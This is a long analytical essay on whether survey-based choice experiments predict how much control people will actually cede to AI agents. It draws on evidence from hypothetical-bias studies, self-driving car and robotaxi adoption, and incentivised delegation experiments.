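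In two food experiments, one on steak and one on salmon, people exaggerated how much they would pay in total but not how much more they would pay for a better version. The steak experiment also overstated how often people would buy at all. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people agreed to pay when the question was hypothetical. If the same pattern holds for AI agents, a survey may overstate how many people would subscribe to one but still measure fairly well how much approval is worth to those who do. That would make the travel survey's $18 figure more credible, but the 14 health studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed can't confirm the pattern, because none tested whether the trade-offs between attributes held in real life.

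The direction of the bias also varies. People usually overstate what they would pay for something they want. But several transport studies found that people understate what they would pay to save time, and in a laboratory experiment on unexpected waiting, the hypothetical value was 70% of the real one. In another experiment, people would pay more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when the food was real. A permission prompt is more like a delay than like something people want to buy, so surveys may understate how much people would give up to avoid prompts, and therefore how willing they are to cede control.

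### Why hypothetical answers differ

Researchers have not agreed on what causes hypothetical bias. The proposed causes have different implications for AI agents, and some could make experiments either overestimate or underestimate how much control people will give agents.

The most common explanation is that respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. Someone who picks an AI travel agent that asks before every action doesn't have to pay its higher price or spend time on its requests, so she seems less willing to give up control than she would be in life. But she doesn't have to deal with a wrong booking either, which makes the agent that acts alone look safer than it is. The survey will probably make people look too cautious about low-cost, reversible tasks, where answering requests is the main burden, but it may make them look too bold about tasks where mistakes are expensive.

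When people aren't bound by their answers, they can also use them to influence the outcome. A respondent who suspects that a company wants to know how much it can charge for approval has a reason to pretend she hardly values it, which raises her stated willingness to cede control. If she fears the company will remove the approval step, she has a reason to insist on it every time.

Surveys also leave out constraints that people face in real choices. Economists usually have the household budget in mind, but users of agents are probably shorter of attention than of money. A respondent can choose frequent approvals in twelve questions in a row without running out of time to give them, so leaving out this constraint lowers stated willingness to cede control. Leaving out workplace rules has the opposite effect. An employee may honestly say that she would let an agent send invoices by itself, but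 if her firm doesn't allow it, her answer will overstate what she delegates.

Social desirability matters most when a choice has a moral side. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found a significant bias when people chose contributions to a wildlife campaign but none when they chose vouchers for themselves. Checking an agent's work sounds responsible, especially if the agent handles a client's money or a patient's records, so people will tend to say they would check more than they really do. The effect is probably small when an agent buys the weekly groceries. It may reverse in a company whose managers are proud of their AI programme, because employees will want to appear at ease with autonomous agents.

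Inattention pulls the shares in a two-option question towards 50%. Suppose 10% of people would really choose an agent that acts alone over one that asks. If a fifth of respondents answer at random, the survey will show 18% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%). Inattention therefore makes people look more willing to cede control than they are when fewer than half would do so, and less willing when more than half would. Some respondents may also save effort by always picking the option that sounds safest, which lowers stated willingness.

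The problem was serious in the German screening survey, where 476 of 1,142 respondents failed Brinkmann and colleagues' attention check by choosing the option that was worse on every attribute. If everyone had guessed at random between the two options, about 571 would have failed. It is unclear whether the 476 were careless or had misunderstood the table. Brinkmann and colleagues excluded them all from their predictions, but some of the remaining 666 may also have guessed and happened to choose the better option.

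The last common explanation is that people can't predict how they will feel in a situation they have not experienced. Psychologists call one form of this the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people who are calm underestimate how pain, fear or impatience will change their choices. Ozdemir and colleagues used a choice experiment to predict epidural use during childbirth in Singapore, and both of their models underestimated it. A respondent asked about AI agents may also underestimate how impatient she will be by the fortieth approval prompt, and so say she would give up less control than she really would. She may also underestimate how alarmed she will be when an agent spends $900 on the wrong flight, and so say she would give up more. Prompts are much more frequent than expensive errors, so impatience will probably matter more for most users.

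Research on new HIV drugs faces a similar difficulty. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies* (Bauermeister, Golub and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that many relied on respondents' ideas of products they had not used. Only 22% of the studies included each respondent's current situation as an option. Surveys about agents need that option too.

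These causes seem more likely to make choice experiments overstate how much control people will keep than understate it, at least for routine tasks with frequent prompts. This prediction is weak because it depends on the size of each effect, which nobody can infer from the health or food studies. For rare, high-stakes decisions, the opposite could easily be true.

### From one decision to a daily setting

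A flu vaccination is a single, irreversible decision, whereas a user can switch an agent's prompts off one day and on again the next. Zhang and colleagues compared one-off choices with those that required a longer commitment, such as a treatment over several months. They found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.59) and concluded that experiments predict both equally well. But they had only 12 sets of results, and they acknowledge that the studies did not follow real behaviour over time. Quaife and colleagues also covered whether people took up a test or treatment, not whether they kept to it.

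The best evidence on how the accuracy of predictions changes over time comes from a study of how much consumers care about companies' social responsibility. Araña and León compared the market shares predicted by a choice experiment with the real ones. The predictions were very accurate at first, but the real shares later changed in ways that the experiment could not reproduce. Similarly, an experiment on approval rules could give accurate predictions for the first week after a product's launch but misleading ones for the end of the year.

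The share of users without prompts also depends on how often people reconsider the setting and what makes them turn prompts back on, and a choice question does not ask about either. Suppose everyone starts with prompts on. Each week, 5% of those who still have prompts switch them off, and 1% of those without prompts switch them back on. After one week, 5% of users have no prompts. After ten weeks the share is 38%, and in the long run it settles at 83%, even though people decide the same way throughout. A survey could predict any one of these figures correctly and be wrong about the other two, so a researcher needs to know both factors to forecast the whole path.

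People also need to think less about a choice they can easily reverse. Parents have reason to consider a vaccination carefully, as they do in a good survey, which may help explain why health experiments predict real choices fairly well. A user who can undo a setting in two clicks may turn off approval prompts for an afternoon because she is in a hurry, then forget to turn them back on. Health studies are therefore a better guide to a deliberate first choice, such as the approval rule a new user must pick during set-up, than to the setting that user has months later.

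The way researchers run health studies may also make choice experiments look more accurate than they are. Researchers usually observe the same people who answered the survey, and some respondents may try to act consistently with their answers. In the study of chlamydia screening, women filled in the questionnaire just before a doctor offered them the test, so the questions may have helped them to decide. Few users of AI agents will have completed a survey about approval rules just before they open the settings menu. In four of the 14 studies, the researchers also had real choices for fewer than half of their respondents. Lambooij and colleagues knew the real choices of only 247 of 896 parents, and nobody knows how well the experiment would have predicted the rest.

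It is also unclear which choice about an agent corresponds to accepting a vaccine. Health experiments tend to predict too many acceptances, but doctors usually recommend accepting. With agents, the cautious and respectable answer is to keep the approval prompts. If health studies overpredict because respondents want to seem sensible, surveys about agents will overstate how many people keep their prompts on. But surveys will overstate how many let the agent act alone if the cause is that people say yes to new things when their answer has no consequences. Forecasters therefore can't use the direction of the error in health research to correct their forecasts of delegation.

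## What people said about self-driving cars and what they did

Researchers have run choice experiments on self-driving cars for about a decade, longer than on any other autonomous system. People can now pay for rides in driverless cars, or for software that drives their own car while they watch. Cars are therefore the best place to compare what people said about giving up control with what they later did.

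### What car buyers said

*Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?* (Daziano, Sarrias and Leard, 2017) reports one of the early experiments, in which 1,260 people from a US online panel chose between cars that differed in energy efficiency and level of automation. The average household was willing to pay about $3,500 for partial automation and $4,900 for full automation. Partial automation therefore accounted for most of the value, and full automation added only $1,400.

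Willingness to pay varied widely around these averages. A significant share of respondents would pay more than $10,000 for full automation, while many would pay nothing. In the most flexible of the three models that Daziano and colleagues estimated, demand was split about evenly between high, modest and none.

Liang and colleagues surveyed 910 people in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chongqing and Changsha in 2022, when companies were already testing self-driving cars in all five cities. Each respondent chose six times among a conventional car, a private self-driving car, and a shared self-driving car ordered on demand. The private self-driving car cost the same as the conventional one, 30% more or 60% more. The options also differed in running costs, waiting time, data security, whether passengers could do other things on the way, and whether the user was liable for a crash.

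On average, respondents would pay 28,300 yuan (about $4,400) more for a private self-driving car if they were not liable for its crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18,300 to 38,300 yuan. For a shared car, they would pay an extra 0.85 yuan per kilometre to avoid liability, which is a lot compared with the survey's fares of 2 to 3 yuan. People evidently see handing over a task as different from handing over responsibility for it.

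The experiment didn't include the ability to take the wheel as an attribute, so it can't show how much people would pay for control itself. The closest measure is the alternative-specific constant for the private self-driving car, which was 1.286. Dividing this by the price coefficient of 0.010 per 1,000 yuan implies that someone with the study's baseline characteristics would pay about 129,000 yuan extra for a self-driving car, before counting any of its listed advantages. That is hard to believe, because the mid-range car in the survey cost only 150,000 yuan and the self-driving version never cost more than 90,000 yuan extra. The constant also includes novelty, prestige and hopes about safety, which are easy to like in a questionnaire.

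Liang and colleagues measured attitudes to risk in two ways. Respondents chose between imaginary lotteries with prizes of up to 8.5 million yuan, and they rated statements such as "I like to do frightening things." The ratings predicted choices about self-driving cars better than the lotteries did. A person one standard deviation more adventurous than average valued a private self-driving car at about 49,000 yuan more. Only one of the six effects estimated from the lotteries was statistically significant. Adventurousness may matter more than how people weigh odds, but the lotteries may also have measured risk attitudes poorly because nobody won or lost money. People who have just described themselves as adventurous may also choose adventurously in the same questionnaire.

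The differences that the researchers could not explain were even larger. One standard deviation in people's taste for a conventional car was worth about 155,000 yuan, roughly the price of the mid-range car. Because tastes varied so much, the first people to buy a self-driving car are unlikely to resemble the average respondent.

### Three ways to give up the wheel

Both experiments asked about owning a car that drives itself. Most of the recorded behaviour comes from two other decisions, hailing a robotaxi and paying for driver-assistance software, and each involves giving up a different kind of control.

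| Decision | What the person gives up | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a self-driving car | The driving on every trip, perhaps for years | The choice of when and where the car goes |
| Hailing a robotaxi | Having a human driver for one trip | The choice of another service next time |
| Paying for supervised driver assistance | Steering and braking while the software is on | Watching the road, taking over and responsibility for the car |

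A robotaxi passenger gives up less control than it may seem, and may even gain some, because she would not have been driving an ordinary taxi either. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one Chinese passenger said that robotaxis "won't deliberately take detours". Another complained that some drivers on Didi, a ride-hailing app, ask for an extra five or ten yuan for their journey back, which the robotaxi service Apollo Go never does. These passengers were comparing a machine with a stranger who had his own interests. A manager who moves her travel bookings from an assistant to an AI agent makes the same kind of comparison, but a traveller who has always booked her own flights does not.

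### Robotaxi fares and rides

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, charges more than its human-driven rivals in San Francisco, but the difference has shrunk. According to In Business Magazine's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*, a Waymo ride in 2025 cost 31% more on average than one with Uber and 41% more than one with Lyft. The figures come from Obi, an app that compares fares. Obi collected prices again between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reported the averages:

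| Service | Average price | Waymo's price compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | |
| Uber | $17.47 | 13% higher |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 27% higher |
| Tesla robotaxi, with a safety monitor in the car | $8.17 | 141% higher |

These prices are quotes from more than 94,000 ride requests that Obi simulated, not fares that people paid, according to Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber*. Quotes from ride-hailing apps also normally leave out the tip. With a 15% tip, the average Uber ride costs $20.09, which is more than the Waymo would have cost.

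Even so, people who choose a Waymo at a higher price show that they don't need a discount to ride without a driver. They may be paying for privacy, a smoother ride or something to tell their friends, and we can't separate these reasons from feelings about control by looking at the fare. Axios reports that Tesla is probably subsidising its rides, and that passengers wait longer because its fleet had about 156 vehicles, compared with roughly 1,000 for Waymo. Tesla's low price therefore doesn't show that passengers dislike its cars.

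*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier. By then the company was operating in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

While rides were growing, Waymo also cut its prices, added cars and opened new areas, so rides would have increased even if nobody's preferences about driverless cars had changed. Rides also fell when the service got worse. In July and August 2026, Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California, 9% fewer than in June. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving.

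In Wuhan, China, Apollo Go's subsidised robotaxi fares were about a third of ordinary taxi fares, according to *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2025). Cai and Wang surveyed 336 people, 60% of whom had already ridden in a robotaxi. About 59% planned to use robotaxis regularly, but only 36% said they would continue to ride often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of taxis, so some of the demand in Wuhan depends on low fares.

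The same respondents seemed keener when they chose between specific trips. In one example, a robotaxi cost 10.42 yuan and an ordinary taxi 12 yuan, a much smaller saving than the two-thirds that Cai and Wang describe. Across ten such scenarios, about half the respondents ranked the robotaxi first at least five times. Cai and Wang call the number of times a respondent did this "adoption behavior", but it is a stated preference, even though many respondents had real experience. They also name sensitivity to cost as the strongest predictor of these choices, but its t-value was only 0.44, and an estimate normally needs a value of about 2 to be distinguishable from zero.

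### Paying to supervise a car

Choosing to use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is closer to the choice facing someone who supervises an AI agent, because the software drives the car but the owner has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to Su Yang's (2026) Chinese report on the company's results, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

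The share of owners who subscribe depends heavily on which owners one counts. Subscriptions amount to about 17% of the more than 10 million cars Tesla has delivered. Some of those cars are no longer on the road, and others are in countries where FSD is not available, so the share among owners who could subscribe must be higher. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that three-quarters of new cars delivered in North America in the quarter included the software, at $99 a month, up from 55% the quarter before.

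A jump of 20 percentage points in three months probably has more to do with how Tesla sells the software than with how drivers feel about control. The 75% also counts people who start a subscription with a new car, some of whom may cancel later. Subscriptions also don't show how much people use the software, since one subscriber may turn it on for every journey and another only in traffic jams.

Tesla buyers are also self-selected. Many may have chosen the brand for its FSD software, which Tesla says is behind much of the recent demand for its cars. If so, the 75% partly reflects who buys a Tesla.

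### People who have ridden and people who have not

Surveys usually find that people with experience of self-driving cars like them better than people without it. In Obi's 2025 survey of more than 500 people in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, 70% of those who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft. According to In Business Magazine, Waymo users also mentioned worries about safety, technical failure and hacking 8–15% less often than people who had never used it.

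The rides may have reassured them, but the same gap could appear even if no ride had changed anyone's mind. If half the people in a city were nervous about robotaxis and only the other half tried one, a survey would find riders much calmer than non-riders, although nobody's feelings had changed. People who had a bad first ride may also stop using the service, leaving the satisfied riders to answer surveys.

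Interviewing the same people before and after their first ride would separate these explanations. Obi's surveys don't do this, but Obi (2026) reports that 63% of respondents said they were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, compared with 35% in spring 2025. The earlier survey covered three cities where Waymo was operating, while the later one covered 2,002 people in all the states that had a robotaxi service. Chance can't explain a difference of 28 percentage points, but a different mix of respondents could explain part of it.

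People's general comfort with self-driving cars is also a poor guide to whether they would trust one for a particular trip. In the later survey, 57% of men and 47% of women said they would trust a robotaxi to pick up a child, while 62% of men and 56% of women said they would trust one to take them to hospital in an emergency. A passenger on the way to hospital can see what the car is doing, which a parent waiting at home can't.

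### A week with a chauffeur

None of these figures measures how people would use a self-driving car of their own. To find out, Harb and colleagues ran a pilot study, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles*, which gave each household a free human chauffeur for 60 hours over seven days. Households were told to treat the service as if they owned a self-driving car. The researchers preferred this to a stated preference survey because such surveys ask about hypothetical situations that are unfamiliar to respondents.

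The main experiment, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for one or two weeks. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, the researchers chose the households from 4,010 that had taken part in an earlier travel survey and agreed to further studies. A smartphone app and a GPS device recorded their journeys between August 2019 and March 2020, including weeks before and after they had the chauffeur.

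With a chauffeur, households made 25% more trips on average than in an ordinary week, and their vehicles travelled 60% farther. The chauffeur was alone in the car for roughly 21 of every 25 additional trips, and trips without a passenger accounted for more than half of the extra distance.

Earlier surveys had already suggested that self-driving cars would lead to much more driving, according to Jalopnik's *Zombie Miles And Napa Weekends*. The experiment measured the increase and showed that households used the chauffeur to do things without them. A choice experiment about which car people would buy can't reveal this, because it treats the car as a replacement for their current one and leaves out the new uses they would find for it.

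The same could happen with AI agents. A survey might correctly predict how many people will let an agent buy groceries without approval, but not that they will also ask it to check prices at five shops every morning, which they never did themselves. The number of unreviewed actions would then grow much faster than the number of people who have switched approvals off.

The chauffeur was an imperfect substitute for a self-driving car. The households did not pay for him, so they had no reason to limit how much they used him, and they had him for only a week or two, so they may have saved up errands for him. They could also trust him as they would any professional driver. The experiment therefore shows what people do once they are willing to hand over the driving, but not how many would be willing to hand it over to a computer.

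Waymo's records don't provide a check on the empty trips in the chauffeur experiment, because the two measure different things. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the distance they covered in California in the third quarter of 2026, compared with roughly a fifth in the experiment. But a taxi has to drive to its next customer, and Waymo decides where its cars wait, whereas the households chose to make their empty trips.

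### A forecast nobody has tested

Nobody appears to have checked the forecast of an early choice experiment on self-driving cars against what people later bought or rode. The available comparisons are indirect, and they can't show whether the experiments correctly measured how much people value control.

Daziano and colleagues estimated that people would pay $3,500 for partial automation, enough for almost three years of FSD at $99 a month. About two-thirds of their respondents had at least modest demand for automation, and three-quarters of Tesla's new North American customers subscribe to FSD. Tesla's figures are a weak check on the study's, even though the two look compatible. The respondents were choosing among cars in general, while Tesla's customers had already chosen a Tesla, and a subscription is much easier to give up than a feature that adds thousands of dollars to the price of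 a car. An estimate twice as high or half as high would have been about as easy to reconcile with Tesla's figures.

Stated premiums for robotaxis are also hard to check. In Obi's 2025 survey, 42.7% of respondents said they would pay up to $10 more for a Waymo. By the end of the year, the average Waymo ride cost only $2.22 more than an Uber and $4.22 more than a Lyft, so we can learn little from the fares about how many people would pay $10 more. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, said that demand "mimics what we see in survey data", but the company's announcement doesn't report how often people who saw all the prices chose a robotaxi.

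Ridership can't show whether a survey predicted people's choices correctly without a record of who had the option. For example, a survey might predict that 40% of ride-hailing customers would choose a robotaxi, and robotaxis might then make 10% of all trips. The prediction would be exactly right if a robotaxi was available for a quarter of all trips, but twice too high if one was available for half of them.

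Many people pay for automated driving, some of them when a human driver would have been cheaper, so the interest people expressed in the surveys was not entirely imaginary. But this indirect evidence supports only the prediction that a market would exist. It doesn't confirm the predicted shares, and we can learn almost nothing from it about people who have not tried the technology.

Obi's app could provide a better test. It shows people the prices and waiting times of competing services side by side, as a choice question does, but users then have to pay for the ride and sit in the car. If Obi recorded which service each user picked, researchers could give some of the same people a choice experiment with the same services and see whether their answers predicted their next ten rides.

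## Delegation experiments in which the outcome is real

Researchers who study the robotaxi market rarely know which options a passenger had. In an experiment, they choose the options themselves, and they can give the choice real consequences by paying participants, or a charity, according to what the person or machine in charge decides. Economists call such experiments incentivised. The stakes are usually small, but participants who hand over a decision have to accept the result.

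Many of these experiments are about algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they outperform people. Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, and other researchers have since reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation.

### Refusing AI or refusing everyone

A traveller who won't let an AI agent choose her hotel may distrust AI, or she may be just as unwilling to let another person choose. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations if the experiment only offers an AI.

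In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two incentivised laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They offered each participant both an AI and a human agent, and measured willingness to delegate to each separately. Participants used both agents too little, even when they knew the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

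Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that what looks like algorithm aversion may largely be a wish to decide for oneself. If so, researchers who survey people only about AI will mistake some of that wish for distrust. This matters for forecasting because a better accuracy record should win over people who distrust AI but will do little to persuade those who want to decide for themselves. People can also underuse a good agent without valuing the choice itself, for example because they overrate their own judgement or doubt that the agent will keep doing better than they would.

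### A donation with and without consequences

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) used a decision some people might be glad to hand over. Participants chose between two donations: $5 for a mosquito net for one child, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The mosquito net was preselected. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and the other half could delegate it to another participant. They knew nothing about how the delegate would decide, and those who delegated never learned which charity got the money.

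In the first study, with 800 participants who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. Some participants had to decide which of the two donations to destroy instead of which to make, but this had no significant effect. People who found the decision very difficult delegated more often (24%) than those who found it very easy (10%).

Participants also explained their decisions. Among those who delegated to the AI, 44% (30 people) wrote that it would make a better decision and 19% (13 people) that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, the figures were 4% (one person) and 44% (12 people). Similar numbers of people therefore handed over responsibility in the two groups. Far more people delegated to the AI, and most of the difference came from those who thought it would decide better. Participants had no evidence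 that it would. The AI was a neural network trained on the answers of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated people like them.

In the second study, Hüholt and Szech tested hypothetical bias directly by telling some participants that no donation would take place. They recruited 894 people in Germany and 3,949 in the US.

| Available delegate | Delegated a real donation | Delegated a hypothetical donation |
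|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Both groups together | 22.8% | 23.3% |

Hypothetical answers understated delegation to AI and overstated delegation to a human. Delegation to AI was more common in both cases, but the gap was about 5 percentage points in the hypothetical choices and 14 in the real ones. The errors cancelled out in the overall delegation rate, so comparing only the overall rates would have shown no hypothetical bias.

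Hüholt and Szech write that delegation to AI was 40% less likely when the consequences were hypothetical. That figure comes from an odds ratio that compares the change in delegation to AI with the opposite change in delegation to humans. Delegation to AI itself was only about 13% lower (25.9 / 29.7 = 0.87).

The proposed explanation is that a real decision carries responsibility, and people convince themselves that AI can take it on. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. The effect is small, but it is a reason for caution about surveys that use trust to explain delegation. Some people may rate an AI highly because they want to hand it a decision.

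The comparison is flawed because participants in the hypothetical groups never had to pick a charity, even if they said they would decide themselves, so keeping the decision took no effort. This could explain why delegation to AI was higher when the donation was real, but not why delegation to humans was lower, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected.

Adding four percentage points to the results of every survey about AI agents would also be unwise. The donation decision had no right answer and affected children in need, whereas few people worry much about ordering washing powder. Even when the donation was real and an AI could decide for them, 70% of participants made the decision themselves.

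### What choosing is worth for its own sake

The $18 a month that people in the travel survey would pay for approval over spending includes both the value of catching errors and the value of having a say. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) measures the value of having a say separately. If a person considers two options equally good, picking between them herself doesn't get her a better outcome, so anything she still pays to do so is for the choice itself.

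The researchers first find two such options. Participants make ten choices between two lotteries. In every question, lottery A has a 75% chance of paying 1,600 points and otherwise pays 600. Lottery B is equally likely to pay 600 points or a larger prize, which changes from question to question. Suppose a participant picks A when B's larger prize is 2,200 points and B when it is 2,300. Further questions narrow the range until the researchers estimate that she values the lotteries equally when the prize is 2,250. Software selects each prize to reveal as much as possible about her preferences and consistency.

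In the second step, she faces exactly this pair of lotteries. She either picks one herself or lets another participant, who receives a fixed fee, pick for her. In ten more questions, she decides between picking for herself at a given price and delegating for free. The price ranges from 600 points down to minus 600, where a negative price is a bonus for picking for herself.

Let U be what either lottery is worth to her, d what choosing is worth to her for its own sake, and p the price of choosing. Choosing gives her U + d − p and delegating gives her U, so she will choose as long as d is greater than p. The price at which she switches is therefore d, whatever the lotteries are worth. If she cares only about her winnings, d is zero, so she would pay nothing to choose but would accept any bonus for doing so.

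Freundt and colleagues ran the experiment online and later repeated it in a laboratory in Switzerland. In another version, participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a person.

| | Person, online | Person, laboratory | Coin toss, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Neutral | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
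| Would pay to avoid choosing | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Average value of choosing | 67 points | 43 points | 33 points |

In the main online experiment, the average value of choosing was 5% of what lottery A was worth (67 / 1,350). Few participants were close to that average. Those who liked to choose would pay 14% to do so, and those who didn't would pay 9% to avoid it. The invented control and hands-off groups in the travel survey were divided in the same way, but in this experiment neither errors nor the time spent on prompts can explain the division.

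The method works only if each participant values the lotteries equally. Freundt and colleagues dropped 370 people for whom they could not find a suitable prize. Of the 743 who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3% picked A and 50.7% picked B, as we would expect if they had no preference. Results were similar among the half of participants who had answered most consistently.

Replacing the human delegate with a coin toss halved the average value people placed on choosing. Some people may like or dislike leaving things to chance, but they could do that with either delegate, so the difference suggests that people value choosing partly because it keeps another person from deciding for them. Freundt and colleagues didn't test an AI delegate. If people see an AI as more like a coin than a person, they should be more willing to delegate to it than to a person, which would fit the higher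 delegation to AI in the hiring, forecasting and donation experiments.

The sums were tiny, since 67 points were worth less than seven pence. In the laboratory, each point was worth at least four times as much. If people valued choosing at a fixed sum of money, its value in points should have fallen to no more than a quarter, but it fell only from 67 to 43. People may therefore care more about choosing when more money is at stake, though 123 students are too few to be sure. One choice between two lotteries is also much easier to enjoy than 208 approval requests a year.

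In one of the online rounds, participants also completed established psychological scales, including one on the desire for control and one on how far people feel in control of their lives. None of the scales was significantly related to how much participants would pay to make the choice themselves. A survey that uses such scales may therefore not reliably predict who will keep approval prompts on.

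### Choices or written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways an AI agent can learn what a user wants, from instructions she writes or from her past choices. They call the instructions "stated preference" and the list of past choices "revealed preference." The first term can mislead readers of choice experiments, where it refers to survey answers.

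The analysis covers 267 US adults. Each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and decided whether the agent should receive the instructions or the list of choices. Participants then made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang used to test two agents based on the model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received only the person's earlier choices, and the other received only the person's instructions. Participants' bonuses came from a lottery that either they or one of the agents had picked, so they had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

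The agent with the past choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71%. With no information about the person, the model still predicted 65%, so the instructions added 6 percentage points and the choices added 9. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the more difficult questions.

The instructions worked less well than the choices because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description of each person from their 13 choices, an agent given that description predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as the agent given the choices. Instructions did worst for people who broke the rules of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to a larger but uncertain one, then switch to the larger prize when both become less likely in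 the same proportion. Among people who never broke these rules, the agent given instructions and the agent given choices performed about equally well.

The agent based on past choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, and the agent based on instructions was more accurate for 28%. The two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people picked the agent that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. With roughly 195 people in that comparison, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 63%, so people may have had a little insight into which agent was better. People did act on their beliefs, since 82% picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those beliefs were often wrong.

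This makes real choices about agents harder to interpret. Someone who chooses written rules over an agent that learns from her past approvals reveals that she expects the rules to serve her better, but she may be wrong.

The result is mildly encouraging for choice experiments, because people conveyed more by choosing between described options than by describing what they wanted. But it isn't evidence about hypothetical bias, because the earlier choices also had consequences and participants made the new ones within the same half-hour or so. Participants also had to give one of the agents its information, so the experiment doesn't measure willingness to delegate.

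### Preferences and reliance

Researchers can also compare the kind of AI help people say they prefer with the kind they rely on. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, gave 216 people in the UK medical and football questions with advice from an AI, and paid them £0.20 for each correct answer. The AI used information selected by human experts, by an algorithm or by both together. Participants who could choose liked the combination best and the algorithm alone least. Participants assigned to one of the three relied on the AI equally, whichever one they had.

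Kornowicz and Thommes call this a remarkable difference between stated preferences and actual use, but the preferences came from 109 people and most of the evidence on reliance came from the other 107, so it doesn't show that anyone acted against their own stated preference. With only about 36 people for each kind of AI, the study could also have missed a modest difference between them. And people can prefer an adviser that experts helped to build and still follow any adviser whose answer looks right, especially when they earn money for being right.

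In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared people's opinions with their own responses. They showed 278 participants product descriptions, customer reviews and AI summaries of reviews, and asked after each stage how likely they were to buy the product for a friend. Participants rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The summaries had more influence when participants saw them first. The study is evidence that people misjudge their own reliance on AI, but it doesn't measure real purchases because nobody bought anything.

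People may also change their minds while they work with an AI. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 21 chess club members who shared each move with an AI partner. One partner chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the player could swap roles every turn. Players usually kept their role, but the baseline for the study's prediction model implies that they switched on about four turns in ten. Before the game, they had said which role they would want with a weaker, equal or stronger partner. They didn't know how strong the AI was during the game, so their choices can't be used to check those answers. But they switched often enough that a single answer would have poorly described how they divided the work.

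Experience with money at stake can change people's decisions too. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, from the German research centre RC Trust, describes experiments with games about sharing and cooperation. Participants were more likely to delegate to AI again if delegating had earned them more than playing the games themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. A survey taken before the first round would not have measured this effect. Users of real agents get less clear feedback, because they seldom find out what they would have gained by doing the task themselves.

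### Two meta-analyses and no correction factor

Forecasters could correct survey results if behaviour differed from attitudes by a constant amount. Two meta-analyses from 2025 compared people's responses to AI with their responses to humans across many experiments. In both, the difference is in standard deviations, and a negative number means people favoured humans.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants. The average was −0.21, a mild aversion to AI. It varied with what the AI did and how researchers measured the response:

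| Comparison | First group | Second group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without or with a behavioural measure | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.29 |
| Without or with incentives to answer truthfully | −0.22 | −0.16 | 0.54 |
| Outside or in the field | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| AI with limited or extensive autonomy | −0.05 | −0.28 | below 0.001 |
| Compared with a human non-expert or expert | 0.01 | −0.27 | 0.01 |

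An effect of −0.23 means the average response to AI is about as favourable as the 41st percentile of responses to humans, or the 44th with a behavioural measure. *Not all AI is created equal* reports in its abstract that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the first three comparisons give this little support. None of the differences is significant, and the difference for field studies is in the opposite direction.

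People were clearly more averse to AI with extensive autonomy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, which used hypothetical choices, found the same pattern within one group of people. The share of choices that rejected every AI adviser rose from 12% when the AI would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on the person's behalf. The comparison with experts may help to explain the donation experiment, in which the alternative to the AI was an ordinary participant.

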